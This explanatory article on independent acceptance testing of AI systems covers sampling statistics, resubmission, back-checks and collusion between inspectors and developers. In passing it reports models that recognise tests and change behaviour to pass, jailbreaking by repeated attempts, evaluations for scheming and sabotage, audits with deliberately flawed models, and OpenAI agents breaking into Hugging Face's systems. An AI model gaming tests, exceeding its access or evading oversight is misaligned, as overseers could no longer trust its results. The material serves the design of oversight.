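# Independent acceptance testing of AI systems: collusion between producers and inspectors, and the gaming of metrics

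## The parties, the verdict and the ways it can be wrong

A customer or regulator uses an acceptance test to decide whether to accept a product, reject it or send it back to the maker for more work. Armies test ammunition before they pay for it, and aviation regulators examine new aircraft designs before airlines may carry passengers in them. The test is independent when someone other than the maker runs it. Makers know their products best, but they gain from a pass, so buyers, governments and the public often want a second opinion.

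Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety claims, which are checkable statements about what a system can do, how well its safeguards hold, how it behaves, or how the company works. Outsiders can seldom check these claims from public information alone. Independent testing could fill this gap, but it can fail in two familiar ways. Inspectors may collude with a producer by reporting what suits it, and producers may game a metric by raising the measured result without improving what the metric is meant to measure.

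### Producer, inspector and principal

The producer is the party whose product or claim is being tested, which for AI is the developer. The inspector tests it and then reports the results or decides whether it passes. The principal is the party the inspector should serve, such as an army, a regulator or the public. A principal relies on an inspector because it lacks the skill, access or time to run the test, and for the same reasons it often cannot tell whether the inspector did the work well.

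With a new airliner, the producer might be Boeing and the inspector the US Federal Aviation Administration. The principal is the travelling public, few of whom could judge a flight-control system. The verdict has force because airlines cannot put the design into service until the regulator approves it. Even here, the roles of producer and inspector can overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, treats the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, where the producer does too much of the inspector's work and commercial pressure overrides safety concerns.

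In one AI example, OpenAI let SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, examine its model Astra before the model's public release in 2026. OpenAI was the producer and SecureBio the inspector. It is less clear who the principal was. The public is the natural candidate, because it would suffer if a model helped someone build a biological weapon, but it was OpenAI that agreed the terms with SecureBio.

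### First, second and third parties

Inspectors also differ in their stake in the product. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies maintain for testing and certification, divides the work by who does it:

- First-party work is the producer's own. It includes work by an outside consultant who acts for the producer and under its control. The tests that AI developers run in-house belong here.
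- Second-party work comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, above all the buyer. A military inspector who checks shells at the factory for the army is a second-party inspector.
- Third-party work comes from someone who is independent of the producer and has no user's interest.

ISO and IEC also place regulators who protect consumers in the second group, because these regulators represent users. Writers on AI tend to use "third party" more loosely, for any inspector who is neither the producer nor the buyer, including government testing institutes.

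In the ISO/IEC scheme, control determines whether an inspector is first-party, so a fee from the producer does not by itself make an outside inspector first-party. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome, and an inspector can have one without the other. For example, a testing firm that takes no orders from a producer may still hope for a pass because it wants the next contract. Many AI evaluators work under contract to the developers they test, and how independent they are is disputed.

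### Measuring, checking, auditing and accepting

Evaluation, verification and audit are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Each is used to answer a different question, and none of them amounts to acceptance.

Evaluation is measurement in which the evaluator sets questions or scenarios, records what the system does and describes the result. In a typical example from July 2026, listed in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. Such a comparison doesn't produce a pass or fail result unless someone sets a pass mark.

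Verification starts from a particular claim and asks whether it is true. In November 2026 Apollo took on a job of this sort at OpenAI. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to assess:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong testing does not bring such subversion out;
- the models have not attempted it during internal use;
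- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

ISO/IEC would probably not call all of this verification. They use that word for claims about past events or existing results, and "validation" for the plausibility of claims about a future use. A claim about whether models have attempted subversion concerns the past, but a claim about whether the company would detect it partly concerns cases that have not yet come up, as do many other safety claims.

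An audit examines an organisation against a standard whose requirements the auditor needs to know before starting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to read internal records, interview staff and examine decision-making as well as models. They propose four levels of assurance to show how far a reader can rely on the result. The wider scope catches problems that a model evaluation cannot, such as monitoring software that covers only some of the places where the company's staff run the model.

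Acceptance is a decision about whether to take delivery, pay, grant a licence or allow a sale. A certificate falls short of this. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, the document that records a pass, gives no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. Its force has to come from elsewhere, sometimes from the law, as with aircraft, and sometimes from customers. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an independent product tester, as evidence that companies will choose to pay for certification if people avoid goods without it.

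### Who tests AI systems, and with what power

The developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems test their own models first. The outside field is small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from autumn 2026, cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide, from the head of a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. They fall roughly into these groups:

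- Government institutes. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research.
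- Nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is among the best known. Others are SecureBio, Transluce and Redwood Research, which studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- Commercial firms. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

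An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI began a version of this arrangement on 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, though critics say the access falls short of an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of work. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which brings the work close to first-party help, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's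 own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Almost all of this work ends in a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. None of these steps gave METR a say in whether a company released a model or kept using it.

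The law did not supply that power either. In autumn 2026, NPR found no law in force that required third-party evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August 2026 that a US executive order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The testing framework that followed is voluntary, and the White House had still not made it public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

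A report can still change what a developer does. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then addressed, but acting on those findings was the developers' choice. In acceptance-testing terms, an AI developer is both the producer and the party that accepts the product, while the outside inspector is an adviser. Apollo Research favours embedded evaluation, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if findings have little influence on actual decisions.

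### Four sources of a false pass

A wrong verdict is either a false rejection, which turns away a product that meets the standard and harms the producer first, or a false pass, which accepts a product that does not meet the standard and harms whoever relied on the verdict. A false pass has four main causes: too little testing, a gamed measure, a colluding inspector, and a standard that does not capture the harm. An outsider may be unable to tell these causes apart, as an invented case shows.

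Suppose a company called Northgate builds a chatbot and claims that it refuses dangerous requests about viruses. The agreed standard allows it to answer no more than one such request in a hundred. An inspector reports sending 50 requests and receiving 50 refusals, and certifies that the chatbot meets the standard. Northgate releases it. Months later, people are getting dangerous help from it.

The simplest explanation is too little testing. The chatbot answers three dangerous requests in every hundred, depending on how the user words them. The inspector was honest and chose the 50 requests at random, but none was worded in a way that would get an answer. The chance of that is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22 per cent. Real evaluators often work under tight limits. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra and received four, after reducing the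 scope of its assessment. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short window gave SecureBio less chance to find a fault, but it does not show that its conclusion about Astra was wrong.

Another possibility is that Northgate gamed the measure. In this case, its engineers got hold of the 50 requests and trained the chatbot to refuse them, but it still answers one in five when they are reworded. The inspector did nothing wrong and had no way of knowing. The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law. Once a measure becomes a target, people try to improve the measure rather than what it was meant to represent. With AI, the product itself may also game the test. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass.

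In the third version, the inspector colluded. The chatbot answered four of the 50 requests. The inspector, who wanted Northgate's business again the next year, decided that those four were badly worded, replaced them with easier ones and reported a clean result. Northgate may not have asked for this, since collusion can be a tacit understanding about what the client would like to read as well as an open bargain. Brundage and colleagues use the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard to give a similar warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

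Finally, the standard may not cover the harm. The chatbot does refuse 999 dangerous requests in a thousand, and the inspector tested it fairly, but people still got help with a dangerous project by breaking it into dozens of small questions, each innocent under the standard. This stretches the idea of a false pass, since the chatbot meets the standard as written but not the need that the principal had in mind and nobody wrote down.

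In a real case from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model, which until recently was often what outsiders got to see, could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work, but the point about timing holds, because a test before public release cannot prevent harm that a model does before anyone has proposed to release it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises the broader worry that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential sources of risk.

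Northgate's certificate is the same in all four versions, so reading it more closely will not distinguish them. A back-check, which is an unannounced second measurement by someone else, might. How much it helps depends on what went wrong and on whether the second inspector brings new questions, as the expected results for Northgate show.

| What went wrong | An honest inspector repeats the same 50 requests | An honest inspector sends 500 new requests of the same kind |
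|---|---|---|
| Too little testing | 50 refusals again | About 15 answers; the chatbot fails |
| Gamed measure | 50 refusals again | About 100 answers; the chatbot fails |
| Colluding inspector | Four answers; the chatbot fails | About 40 answers; the chatbot fails |
| Standard that misses the harm | 50 refusals again | Probably one answer or none; the chatbot passes |

Repeating the original test exposes only the collusion, while a larger test with new requests also exposes the gaming and the thin sampling. The larger test is the better choice if the inspector has the resources for it. Neither test reveals the faulty standard. To find that fault, someone would have to give a tester the whole project and see how much of it they could complete with the chatbot's answers.

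## How a test result becomes an accept or reject decision

Before sending the first request, Northgate's inspector had to know how many requests to send and how many dangerous answers to tolerate. Statisticians call these two numbers a sampling plan, and write n for the sample size and c for the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass. With n = 50 and c = 1, the inspector tests 50 items, accepts the product if no more than one fails, and otherwise rejects it.

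In the 1920s, Dodge and Romig, two engineers at the Bell System, the American telephone group, developed such plans for parts that arrived in lots, meaning batches from one source that the maker offers together. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they wanted to protect the buyer from bad lots with as little inspection as possible. When they published their full tables as *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), they stressed that they used the number of defects in a sample to decide what to do next with the lot, not to estimate its quality.

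### The two risks

The producer's risk is the chance of a false rejection, and the consumer's risk is the chance of a false pass. To quantify these risks, the parties have to define a good product and a bad one, usually by choosing a low defect rate that the buyer will accept and a higher one that the buyer wants to reject. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of an online handbook from the American standards agency, gives 1 to 20 per cent as the typical range for each risk. Dodge and Romig set the consumer's risk at 10 per cent, which they had found most useful in practice.

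Take a buyer who is content with 1 per cent defects and wants to keep out products with 8 per cent. If a share p of the items is defective and the inspector draws the sample at random, the chance of a pass with n = 50 and c = 1 is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^50 + 50 × p × (1 − p)^49

For the 1 per cent product this comes to 0.605 + 0.306, so it passes about 91 per cent of the time and the producer's risk is 9 per cent. For the 8 per cent product it comes to 0.015 + 0.067, so the consumer's risk is about 8 per cent. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of a pass against the defect rate. The curve slopes gently for a sample this small, so a product with 4 per cent defects, four times the rate the buyer is content with, still passes 40 per cent of the time.

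Lowering c without changing n reduces the buyer's risk but raises the producer's, while a larger sample can reduce both. Dodge and Romig work through an example with a lot of 1,000 pieces. The buyer accepts a 10 per cent chance of taking a lot with 3 per cent defects, and the producer's ordinary output has 0.45 per cent. A sample of 75 with no failures allowed gives the buyer that protection, and so does a sample of 170 with two allowed. However, the zero-failure plan rejects 29 per cent of the producer's ordinary lots, against 4 per cent for the larger sample. Their procedure also requires inspecting every remaining piece of a rejected lot, which brings the average to 340 inspections per lot under the zero-failure plan and 205 under the other.

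Inspectors can also let the size of the sample depend on what they find. In Dodge and Romig's double sampling, the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects and rejects it if the sample has very many. If the count falls in between, the inspector takes a second sample and adds the two counts together. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* calls this an important precursor of the theory that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) lets the investigator choose both risks in advance and then add cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide.

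Wald's test keeps a running ratio of how probable the results so far would be from the bad product to how probable they would be from the good one. The ratio starts at 1. With the 8 and 1 per cent products, each clean item multiplies it by 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93, and each failure multiplies it by 8. For roughly the same two risks as the plan with n = 50, the inspector accepts when the ratio drops below 0.09, rejects when it climbs above 10, and otherwise tests another item. A run of 33 clean items from the start is enough for acceptance, and two failures among the first 26 items are enough for rejection.

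### When a rejected product comes back

Double sampling and Wald's test both keep early failures in the count, so a producer who asks for a fresh test is asking the inspector to discard results that either method would include.

Suppose the 8 per cent product fails, and the producer resubmits it unchanged. The inspector draws 50 new items, and the product again has an 8 per cent chance of passing. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.917 to the power of 8, or about one half. So a producer willing to resubmit it up to eight times will get it accepted about half the time.

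| Defective items | Passes on a single submission | Passes at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 4% | 40% | 98% |
| 6% | 19% | 81% |
| 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 3% | 24% |

Even if all eight inspections are honest, the producer needs to pass only one. An inspector who pooled the eight samples would expect about 32 failures in 400 items, compared with about four for the 1 per cent product, and could easily tell the two apart. Eight attempts is realistic, since some carbines in Soviet arms factories went before the military inspectors eight times each.

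Buyers have written several rules against this. The basic one appears in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), which the American armed forces had to use. A supplier could resubmit a rejected lot only after re-examining or retesting every unit and removing or correcting the defective ones. Suppose a factory keeps sending lots of 1,000 with 8 per cent defects. If someone corrects every rejected lot, the buyer receives about 0.6 per cent defects on average, according to the formula in NIST's handbook. If the factory resubmits rejected lots unchanged until they pass, the buyer receives 8 per cent.

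The military standard also penalized repeated failure. When two out of five consecutive lots failed on first submission, the inspector moved to tightened inspection, which had tougher criteria for a pass. The supplier could return to normal inspection only after five consecutive lots had passed on first submission, so a pass on resubmission did not count. If five lots were rejected under tightened inspection, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a revision of the same standard, suspended the acceptance procedure until the supplier took corrective action.

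*MIL-PRF-19500P*, an American specification for military semiconductors, has a narrower rule. For most of the tests it covers, a failed lot may be retested once, and only if analysis of the failed devices finds a defect that screening the whole lot again can remove. The retest doubles the sample and allows no failures. For the plan with n = 50, that would mean testing 100 items with c = 0. A product that still failed on 8 per cent of items would pass about once in 4,000 retests. A product that failed on 1 per cent would pass only 37 per cent of its retests, so the rule would be hard on an honest producer who was unlucky the first time.

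FAR's *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), a standard clause in US government contracts, bars a contractor from offering rejected or corrected goods again without disclosing the earlier rejection. It also lets the government charge the contractor for the extra cost of the retest. The charge preserves some of the financial penalty of rejection, which matters because rejection is partly meant to put pressure on the supplier. ISO (1991) describes its sampling plans as a way to push suppliers towards better quality through the "economic and psychological pressure" of having batches rejected.

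AI developers would find the disclosure rule easy to follow and the screening rule nearly impossible. A developer cannot remove the bad answers from a model's future output the way a factory can sort the bad shells out of a lot. It can retrain the model on the requests that failed, but this may fix little beyond those requests, and it may change answers that were fine before. The retrained model is in effect a new product, so an inspector has to test it with new requests to learn its defect rate. The inspector also needs to know how many earlier versions failed, and on which requests.

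### How many clean trials a claim needs

Safety claims about AI often concern harms so serious that nobody wants to allow a single failure in the test. This makes the arithmetic simple. If a system gives a harmful output with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The inspector wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent for a system that is only just bad enough to break the claim. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

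n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the number of clean trials needed is close to 3/p. A claim of fewer than one harmful output in 100 needs 299 clean trials, a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 needs 29,956, and a claim of fewer than one in a million needs about three million. At this level of confidence, Northgate's 50 refusals rule out only failure rates above 5.8 per cent, while the agreed standard is 1 per cent.

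The 5 per cent is the chance that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test by luck. It can easily be mistaken for the chance that the developer's claim is false, which also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe before the test.

A zero-failure test can also reject good systems, as it could Bell's ordinary lots. A chatbot with one harmful output in 100,000, ten times better than the claim requires, has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. The inspector could agree in advance to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

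Standard industrial tables offer little help with rarer harms. The lowest acceptable defect level in the Department of Defense's 1989 edition is 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would produce about a thousand harmful outputs daily. The edition itself warns against using its plans where producers can achieve defect rates measured in parts per million. For defects that could make a product unsafe, the 1963 edition reserved the right to inspect every unit, but this is impossible for a chatbot because most of its conversations have not happened yet.

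The inspector also has to notice a failure when it happens. Dodge and Romig assumed in their theory that the inspection "never overlooks a defect". That was reasonable for the brightness of a lamp, but harmful answers can be hard to recognise, especially in technical subjects. If the people or programs that grade the answers catch only 60 per cent of the harmful ones, the inspector needs about 50,000 clean trials instead of 30,000.

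### Where AI systems depart from the assumptions

Dodge and Romig describe how Bell's inspectors could take a random sample by numbering a set of chips to match the pieces in the lot, mixing them in a bowl and drawing out as many as the sample needs. An inspector of an AI system can't sample this way because there is no list of the requests that people will make after release. The inspector has to write or collect requests that seem likely, and the resulting failure rate applies to requests of that kind.

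Some users deliberately make very different requests, searching for a wording that gets round the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and trying again after each refusal. Like the producer with the rejected lot, they need only one success. If each attempt had an independent one in 10,000 chance of working, a person who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from refusals and share what works. Once somebody posts a successful wording online, the average failure rate in the inspector's sample is of little use for predicting what the next user can do with that wording.

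*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, addresses part of this problem. They estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour for each test request, then studied how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of requests grew. The rise was regular enough to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on counting failures, because a test can contain no harmful answers and still include a few requests that nearly produced one. But the forecast extrapolates from the requests that the researchers sampled, so it may not cover an attacker with a new method.

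Trials that aren't independent can provide less evidence than their number suggests. An inspector who needs 30,000 trials may write 300 requests and have a program reword each one 100 times. If the model treats all the versions of a request alike, the 30,000 trials provide no more evidence than 300 would, which is enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in 100 but far too little for one in 10,000. An older standard, BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, assumes that faults occur at random and independently, and advises inspectors to count an item once if one fault in it may have caused the others. It probably makes sense to count a long conversation once, too, if one successful trick in it leads to a dozen dangerous answers.

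Test questions for AI models often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for these groups could make the margin of error on popular tests more than three times as large. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a threefold increase is like losing eight-ninths of them.

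Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) that the usual formula for error bars badly understates the uncertainty when a test has few questions. Northgate's result of 50 refusals out of 50 is an extreme case, because the formula gives an error of zero, as if the inspector had proved that the chatbot always refuses. The zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate. Small samples are likely to remain common in tests for dangerous abilities, where the stakes are highest, because many of these tests need specialists to write and grade them.

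A verdict on a lot also assumes that the lot doesn't change after the test. Developers update models after release, connect them to new tools, and change the instructions and filters around them. Any of these changes can alter the failure rate without visibly changing the product. Thirty thousand trials of the spring version without a failure are some evidence about the summer version, but how much depends on what changed, which an outsider may not know. A sensible certificate would name the exact version and safeguards the inspector tested and list the changes that require a new test.

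Finally, a weak test may not bring out an ability that the system has. Evaluators call the work of bringing it out elicitation. Consider a model that can plan a dangerous experiment only if it has a search tool and ten attempts. An inspector who gives it one attempt and no tool will see it fail every time, even over 30,000 trials. The zero-failure rule doesn't protect against this error, because it deals with bad luck in the sample. More trials of the same kind would only make the wrong conclusion look more secure. Better elicitation takes time, skill and access, so having only four days with Astra limited the strength of SecureBio's test as well as the number of trials.

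One confirmed success refutes a claim that a model can't do something, but a long run of failures supports the claim only to the extent that the inspector seriously tried to disprove it.

### What a rejection rate shows

A principal who oversees many inspections more often sees a summary, such as the share of submissions that inspectors rejected, than the result for each product. The principal cannot safely infer better quality from a falling rejection rate, or strict inspection from a high one.

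Let d be the share of submissions that are truly defective, s the detection rate (the share of those that the inspector turns down) and f the false rejection rate (the share of good submissions that the inspector also turns down). The rejection rate r is then

r = d·s + (1 − d)·f

The first term of the sum is the share of submissions that are defective and rejected, and the second is the share that are good but rejected. In a sampling plan, f is the producer's risk and 1 − s is the consumer's risk. With n = 50 and c = 1, an honest inspector who sees only products with failure rates of 1 per cent or 8 per cent has f of about 9 per cent and s of about 92 per cent. If a fifth of the submissions are the 8 per cent kind, the inspector rejects about 26 per cent of all submissions, and more than a quarter of the rejected products are good.

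The total is ambiguous. If f is zero and the rejection rate falls from 15 to 12 per cent, for example, the cause could be better products or a laxer inspector.

| | Defective share (d) | Detection rate (s) | Rejection rate (r) | Defective products accepted per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 20% | 75% | 15% | 50 |
| Products improve | 16% | 75% | 12% | 40 |
| Inspector grows laxer | 20% | 60% | 12% | 80 |

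The principal sees a 12 per cent rejection rate either way, but twice as many defective products get through if the inspector has grown lax. The fall in rejections at Soviet civilian factories in 1987 raises the same problem. The rejection rate can also fall because the inspector stops rejecting good products. If d stays at 16 per cent and s at 75 per cent, an inspector who used to reject 3.6 per cent of the good products and now rejects none will also report a fall from 15 to 12 per cent.

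Resubmissions also make the rejection rate harder to interpret. A bad lot that fails four times adds four rejections to the record, so the rate can fall just because factories stop resubmitting rejected lots. The Department of Defense's 1989 edition avoids this by using only first inspections to calculate a supplier's average quality. A principal who wants to compare rejection rates between years should also count only first inspections.

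### Back-checks and planted defects

The principal needs information from outside the inspector's report, such as a back-check on a random selection of accepted products. In the example above, an accurate back-check of 500 accepted products would find about 23 defective ones if products had improved and about 45 if the inspector had become lax. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers used back-checks on the auditors of industrial plants. To estimate false rejections as well, the principal would have to back-check some rejected products.

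Two honest inspectors will often get different results because each draws a different sample. If 8 per cent of items are defective, one inspector may easily find two defects in a sample of 50 and the other six. *DPSCM 4155.6*, a US Defense Logistics Agency procedure, therefore limits how far the original and reinspection counts may differ. If the difference is within the limit, the original result stands; otherwise, the reinspection result replaces it. A principal who treated every small difference as misconduct would soon accuse honest inspectors. However, a pattern of differences that all favour the producer deserves attention, even if each one is within the limit.

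Planted defects measure the detection rate directly. The principal slips products with known faults into the ordinary flow and counts how many the inspector turns down. Products known to be good can go in as well, to measure false rejections. With s and f in hand, the principal can rearrange the formula to find the true share of defective submissions:

d = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the rejection rate is 12 per cent and f is zero. If the inspector catches 60 per cent of the planted defects, d is 20 per cent and the products have not improved, but if the inspector catches 75 per cent, d is 16 per cent and the products have improved.

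With 40 plants, an inspector whose true detection rate is 75 per cent could easily score between about 62 and 88 per cent. To have a good chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 75 to 60 per cent, the principal would need about 150 plants in each period. That is practical for ammunition or invoices but much harder for AI models, because each plant may be a whole model that somebody has to train with a hidden flaw. Researchers have, however, run audits using models trained this way.

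The planted faults must also resemble the faults that matter, because a team's detection rate applies only to faults like those it faced. A team that finds every crude fault may still miss a subtle one. The products containing planted faults must also look like ordinary submissions. Otherwise, an inspector who wants to keep a client happy can get an excellent score by rejecting every product that looks planted, and still pass the client's own products.

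## Why producers and inspectors collude

A back-check shows a principal that an inspector has let bad products through, but to prevent this, the principal needs to know what the inspector stands to gain. Economists usually start with an inspector who gains nothing from passing bad products, and ask how much inspection it takes to keep the producer honest.

### An honest inspector

Suppose that Northgate, the invented chatbot company, could save $4 million by skipping safety work that the standard requires. Call this gain g. If the inspector catches it, Northgate has to do the work after all and also loses F, which is $6 million in fines and delayed sales. If q is the chance of being caught, skipping the work earns Northgate on average

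(1 − q) × g − q × F

This falls to zero when q reaches g/(g + F), which is 4/10 here, so cheating loses money if the chance of being caught is above 40 per cent. An inspector who notices 75 per cent of faults would need to examine only a little over half of all submissions to achieve this.

The principal is also tempted to skip inspections, because inspecting an honest producer looks like a waste of money. Suppose an inspection costs $200,000 and always finds the fault, and each fault found spares the principal $4 million of harm. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if Northgate cheats at least 5 per cent of the time. If neither side can commit in advance, Northgate ends up cheating 5 per cent of the time and the principal inspecting 40 per cent of the time. Doubling F would cut inspections to 25 per cent and leave the cheating rate unchanged. The principal can escape this by publicly committing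 to an inspection rate slightly above the one at which Northgate would break even by cheating.

### An inspector with a verdict to sell

The inspection game assumes that every fault the inspector finds reaches the principal. The economist Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), which studies organisations with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the productive work. The supervisor corresponds to the inspector and the agent to the producer.

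In one of his examples, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty ones and reports the number. If the engineer and the worker cannot trade favours, a flat wage gives the engineer no reason to lie, and the principal can simply pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

The engineer's flat wage stops working once the engineer and the worker can make a private deal. Every fault in the report costs the worker money, so the worker will pay something to keep it out, and the engineer loses nothing by agreeing. Docking the engineer's pay for reported faults would make matters worse. In Tirole's extreme case, where the principal can observe only delivery, the engineer's report becomes worthless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. If the principal can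 later observe something related to quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that and recover part of the report's value.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applies the same structure to regulation, with Congress as principal, an agency as supervisor and a monopoly as agent. The monopoly knows whether its costs are low, and it profits if Congress thinks they are high. The agency sometimes finds proof of the true costs. It can show Congress this proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot forge proof. To keep the agency honest, Congress has to pay it more for proof that costs are low than the monopoly could profitably offer it to stay silent.

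For an acceptance test, the comparison has four steps:

1. The producer works out G, its gain from a false pass. Once the inspector has found the fault, a false pass lets Northgate keep its $4 million and avoid the $6 million loss, so G is $10 million.
2. The producer allows for k, the extra cost of hiding the transfer. Cash may need false invoices, and a favour is often worth less to the inspector than it costs to provide. If the producer spends 1 + k dollars to give the inspector a benefit worth one dollar, at most G/(1 + k) can reach the inspector.
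3. The inspector weighs the risk. If p is the chance of exposure and L the loss that would follow, the expected loss is pL.
4. The inspector adds R, the reward that an honest rejection would have brought.

A side deal therefore pays when

G/(1 + k) > pL + R

Laffont and Tirole's own condition has the same form, except that they count the risk of punishment as part of k. Keeping pL separate shows how large the punishment has to be. If k is 1, half the money is lost in hiding the deal, and up to $5 million can reach the inspector. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent and the inspector receives no reward for a rejection, L must be at least $25 million for the expected loss to match that bribe.

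| Change to the example | Smallest L that stops the deal |
|---|---|
| None | $25 million |
| Chance of exposure rises from 20% to 40% | $12.5 million |
| Hiding costs rise from k = 1 to k = 3 | $12.5 million |
| Inspector earns $1 million for an honest rejection | $20 million |
| Producer's gain from a false pass halves to $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Producer's loss F for a reported fault doubles to $12 million | $40 million |

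Doubling F, as in the last row, makes the producer behave better if the inspector is honest, because it lowers the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent. But it also raises the value of a false pass to $16 million, so the producer can offer a larger bribe to an inspector who can be tempted. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, found the same effect in a model of shareholders, managers and auditors, where a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer. They concluded that maximum deterrence is not desirable.

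### Small inspectors and large producers

An inspector can't lose more than it has. Suppose Northgate's inspector is a testing firm worth $3 million, counting its future profits. Even if exposure were certain, the firm would lose only $3 million, while the deal could bring it $5 million. More back-checking alone could not close this gap. NECSI, an American institute that studies complex systems, describes research that similarly concluded that regulatory capture is virtually certain when the benefit to the corporation far outweighs the cost to the regulator.

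"Virtually certain" is probably too strong for inspectors in general. Some people would refuse $5 million to hide a danger, and a nonprofit's staff may care more about its mission than its finances. Prison and professional bans can also take away more than money. But a principal who relies on these motives has to judge the inspectors' character, and the condition helps show when a principal is doing so.

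The principal can also stop the deal by raising R, the reward for an honest rejection, or by lowering G. With L at $3 million and the chance of exposure at 20 per cent, R would have to be at least $4.4 million for each rejection. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does some of both. It pays the agency for incriminating reports, and when the agency claims to have found nothing, it gives a monopoly with high costs weaker incentives to cut them, because strong incentives would increase the profit from hiding low costs. Congress accepts some inefficiency to reduce the gain from collusion. An AI regulator could lower G by letting a developer release a model to a few customers first and then to more, with a separate test at each stage, since each false pass would then be worth less.

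In Laffont and Tirole's solution, no one pays a bribe, but the threat of bribery raises what Congress pays the agency and makes the monopoly less efficient. So a lack of scandals doesn't show that collusion is harmless to the principal.

A producer can also pay an inspector not to look for failures. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal, made beforehand, not to look. The second kind leaves less evidence, because an inspector who never tried the difficult requests has no failed results to hide. If a back-check reveals the omission, the test may look weak rather than dishonest.

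### Collusion without a bribe

Tirole thought that most hidden transfers are non-monetary, because money is easier to use as evidence. His examples include workers who avoid making trouble for a foreman who covers for them, and defense contractors that hire the officials who dealt with them. The parties rarely need an explicit agreement.

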